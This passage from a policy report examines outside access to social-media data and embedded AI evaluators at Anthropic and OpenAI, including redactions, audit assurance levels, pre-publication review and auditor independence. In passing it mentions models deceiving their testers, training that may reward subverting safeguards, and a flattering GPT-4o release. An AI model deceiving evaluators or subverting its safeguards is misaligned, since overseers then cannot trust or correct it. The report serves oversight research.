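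By 16 September 2026, more than ten months after this route opened, the coordinators had not approved a single application. Bruns describes them as major gatekeepers who question applicants over several rounds. The Irish coordinator handles most of the large platforms, which probably adds to the delay. Bruns's notes don't include the number of applications or refusals. Without approvals, there were no results, and the platforms had not yet needed to use their right to object.

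The platforms had argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although the platforms themselves regularly sell such data to customers. The strict conditions address that concern, but so far they have kept all researchers out. The Commission's own investigators have had much better access and obtained internal documents for the TikTok case.

### Britain's plan

Britain has no equivalent scheme yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government powers to create one for research into online safety, and Scott and Seiling (2025), in *In Critical Condition*, expected the scheme to start in 2027 at the earliest.

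In September 2026, a taskforce funded by a British research programme proposed what such access might look like. Boutopoulou (2026), the lead author of the taskforce's report, summarises it in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The taskforce recommends an independent intermediary, set up by law, to give researchers data they cannot collect themselves. It also recommends legal protection for people who scrape public posts for public-interest research, and better ways for users to donate their own data.

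An intermediary could spare researchers from making separate arrangements with each platform, and small universities might not need their own secure systems. But the government still has to decide how the intermediary would be governed, who would pay for it and how it would deal with the platforms. The Irish bottleneck suggests it will also need enough staff to process applications. Clearer guidance on scraping could come much sooner, since researchers already know how to scrape.

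### What the AI companies promised and what they wanted

Access to AI developers depends mostly on contracts. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine may eventually let researchers request some of OpenAI's data under Article 40(4), but nobody knows whether that would include the rewards used in training.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations.

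The companies feared that evaluators in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because evaluators work with competitors. But these companies also hire one another's researchers, as the departures from DeepMind showed, so a few evaluators may not add much to the risk. A harder problem, which another source described to Reuters, is that the information a company values most can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

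Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve newcomers' reports until they understood its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it generally cut confidential details and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts.

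### What METR could publish about Anthropic

A week later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

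METR published its first results from this arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do the research.

Readers could see little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and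 could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

METR had reported far less trouble with redactions in its pilot with four companies earlier in the year. The new arrangement gave evaluators much deeper access, but the public did not see correspondingly more. This is not surprising, since evaluators with deeper access see more of what a company wants to protect.

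A House of Commons committee couldn't get the evidence either. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### OpenAI's four assessors

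Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. The access appeared much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

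Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can examine a few models, including their raw chains of thought, and a selection of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

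Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, describes a longer pilot in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's two reports will cover whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. Apollo's evaluators will have access to selected training data and records of changes to training, so they should be able to investigate matters that METR could not with its earlier questionnaire.

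| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor sees | Who controls publication | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(4) | A national regulator | The data named in the request | The researcher | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | METR, subject to redactions | First results in November |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records | Apollo, subject to redactions | Two reports planned |
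| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | A handful of models and selected tests | Transluce, subject to redactions | Six-week pilot from early December |

OpenAI's conditions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For example, Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers.

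The other condition is that Apollo can publish something an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company has good reason to stop an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact. But some of the most revealing evidence about the flattering version of GPT-4o was that expert testers had felt uneasy before the launch, and an evaluator who heard this from an employee would need OpenAI's confirmation or another source to publish it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

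Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. His view seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the limits were temporary.

### Auditors before standards

Outside audits should soon become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary agreement the companies signed in September.

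The companies are supposed to have auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December can start learning how the company works, but will have no common standard to judge it against. Companies could also hire auditors on very different terms before then.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a way to compare such terms. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can justify.

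- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the next goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

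METR's access to Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 than Transluce's access to OpenAI is. At either level, a company that wanted to hide a reward like the one based on thumbs-up ratings might succeed. The levels are useful partly because readers could learn this from them, whereas a company can now call both two weeks of testing and six months inside its offices "independent".

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to see model internals, training processes, records of a company's decisions and how it allocates its computing power. To limit leaks, a company might show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site, or have an AI system summarise it. The public would get a redacted report or a summary, while the board and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Some of the paper's contributors are from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain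 work from such a system, but these contributors also know better than most people what current contracts leave out.

### Reviewing research before publication

An audit lets a company continue its research while someone else examines it, but governments could instead restrict the research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how they might enforce an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and lists 28 possible methods. One is pre-publication review, in which organisations doing high-risk research would submit their results to an official body before publishing them. Reviewers would check whether the work fell into a prohibited category, perhaps using automated classifiers.

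Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two American precedents, the default classification of nuclear weapon designs and secrecy orders on patents. Scher also suggests having researchers register their plans in advance, so that reviewers could catch prohibited work before anyone did it.

The paper does not settle on a definition of prohibited research, which reviewers would depend on. For example, a reviewer of the advantage formula that DeepSeek published in February 2024 would have seen a way to train a model on maths problems. They would have had to foresee that it would become central to R1 a year later. Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

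Reviewers would also need rare expertise. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the most advanced AI, and many of the best candidates presumably work for the companies under review or their rivals. Reviewers would see valuable unpublished results, so the reviewing body would need its own protection against leaks.

Reviewers would still have work to do after automated screening. Suppose they receive 1,000 papers a month, of which ten are prohibited, and a classifier catches nine of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless papers. Reviewers would have to read about 59 papers to find the nine, which would delay about 50 harmless papers, and the tenth prohibited paper would still be published.

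Even a perfect reviewer would see only what people submit. Scher cites research finding that about half of the improvements in methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A group could hide that much equipment in an office. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best for finding secret projects, and automated checks of code and AI use to work best for monitoring known organisations.

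Pre-publication review might delay imitators, as Gregory Breit's committee did in 1940. But by itself it would not stop a company from using a harmful method on its own users if the company never intended to publish it. A review body that could block papers might also block a study exposing such a method, unless its rules protected findings about harm. Maria's request for the test results would be far more useful than review in the case of Ana's feed.

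### Do companies control their auditors?

Auditors may go easy on companies that choose and pay them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's first audience will be OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, though Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

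Auditors who refuse payment can still face some pressure. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on OpenAI for access and hopes to get more next year. METR has admitted that its need for good relations influenced which redactions it challenged.

Yet METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after the first criticism, which is some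 evidence that a company will not always punish an auditor for disagreeing.

One evaluator's record cannot show what a new firm would do, especially if Anthropic can approve the new firm's reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and companies. They also recommend an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States. These measures would help more than a promise of independence, since a company can break its promise when it dislikes a draft.

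Independent auditors aren't necessarily competent, either. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of evaluation science. An honest auditor with a poor test can still give false reassurance, as OpenAI's own tests did before the sycophancy launch.

### Journalists and poorer universities

Article 40(4) excludes journalists who do not belong to a research organisation. This is a serious omission, because newspapers published much of the most damaging evidence about Facebook and Instagram. Newsrooms can still collect public posts or rely on leaks, but they have no right to see the results of a company's experiments.

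The conditions also favour universities with lawyers and data security staff. Maria has to apply to each platform separately, so comparing the same experiment on three feeds would take three applications. Researchers outside the EU can apply in principle, which is more generous than some of the platforms' own programmes, but a university in Nairobi or Dhaka may find the security standard harder to meet than the legal test. GESIS has begun advising applicants, and Boutopoulou argues that new routes to data will be little use unless researchers are equipped to use them.

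Access to AI developers is even narrower, because each company deals with only a few organisations. Barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would make good evaluators even scarcer and make it harder for one person to notice that two companies had made the same mistake.

Some exclusion is hard to avoid, because each additional person with access could leak information. But the companies could publish more of the information that poses little risk. If OpenAI published a list of its reward signals, Apollo would not need to spend part of its four months identifying them, and journalists could ask about them too.

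### Findings that nobody else can check

METR's work at Anthropic shows why hidden evidence is a problem even when the auditor is honest. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine them. Other experts might have weighed the evidence differently, but they cannot see it. The two organisations' broad agreement is reassuring, though Anthropic also decided what readers could see.

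Platform research under Article 40(4) has an advantage here. If the Irish coordinator approved Maria's request, another researcher could apply for the same data and check her analysis. The check would be slow, but the company could not choose a friendlier researcher to do it.

An AI company could similarly give a second evaluator the same access as the first and let both publish their conclusions. That would reveal mistakes and differences of judgement without giving the evidence to rivals. It would cost more, and the company could still fool both teams by hiding something from them. Outsiders can repeat some tests on released models, although they usually cannot read the raw chains of thought.

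Redactions could also expire. Downloadable models trail closed ones by only months, so details of a training method will often lose much of their value to competitors within a year. Publishing the details then would let others check METR's conclusions, even if too late to influence the decisions those conclusions informed. Information that could help someone build a weapon would need to stay secret for longer, but Anthropic did not give that reason for these redactions. White called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess, and gave no date for lifting them.
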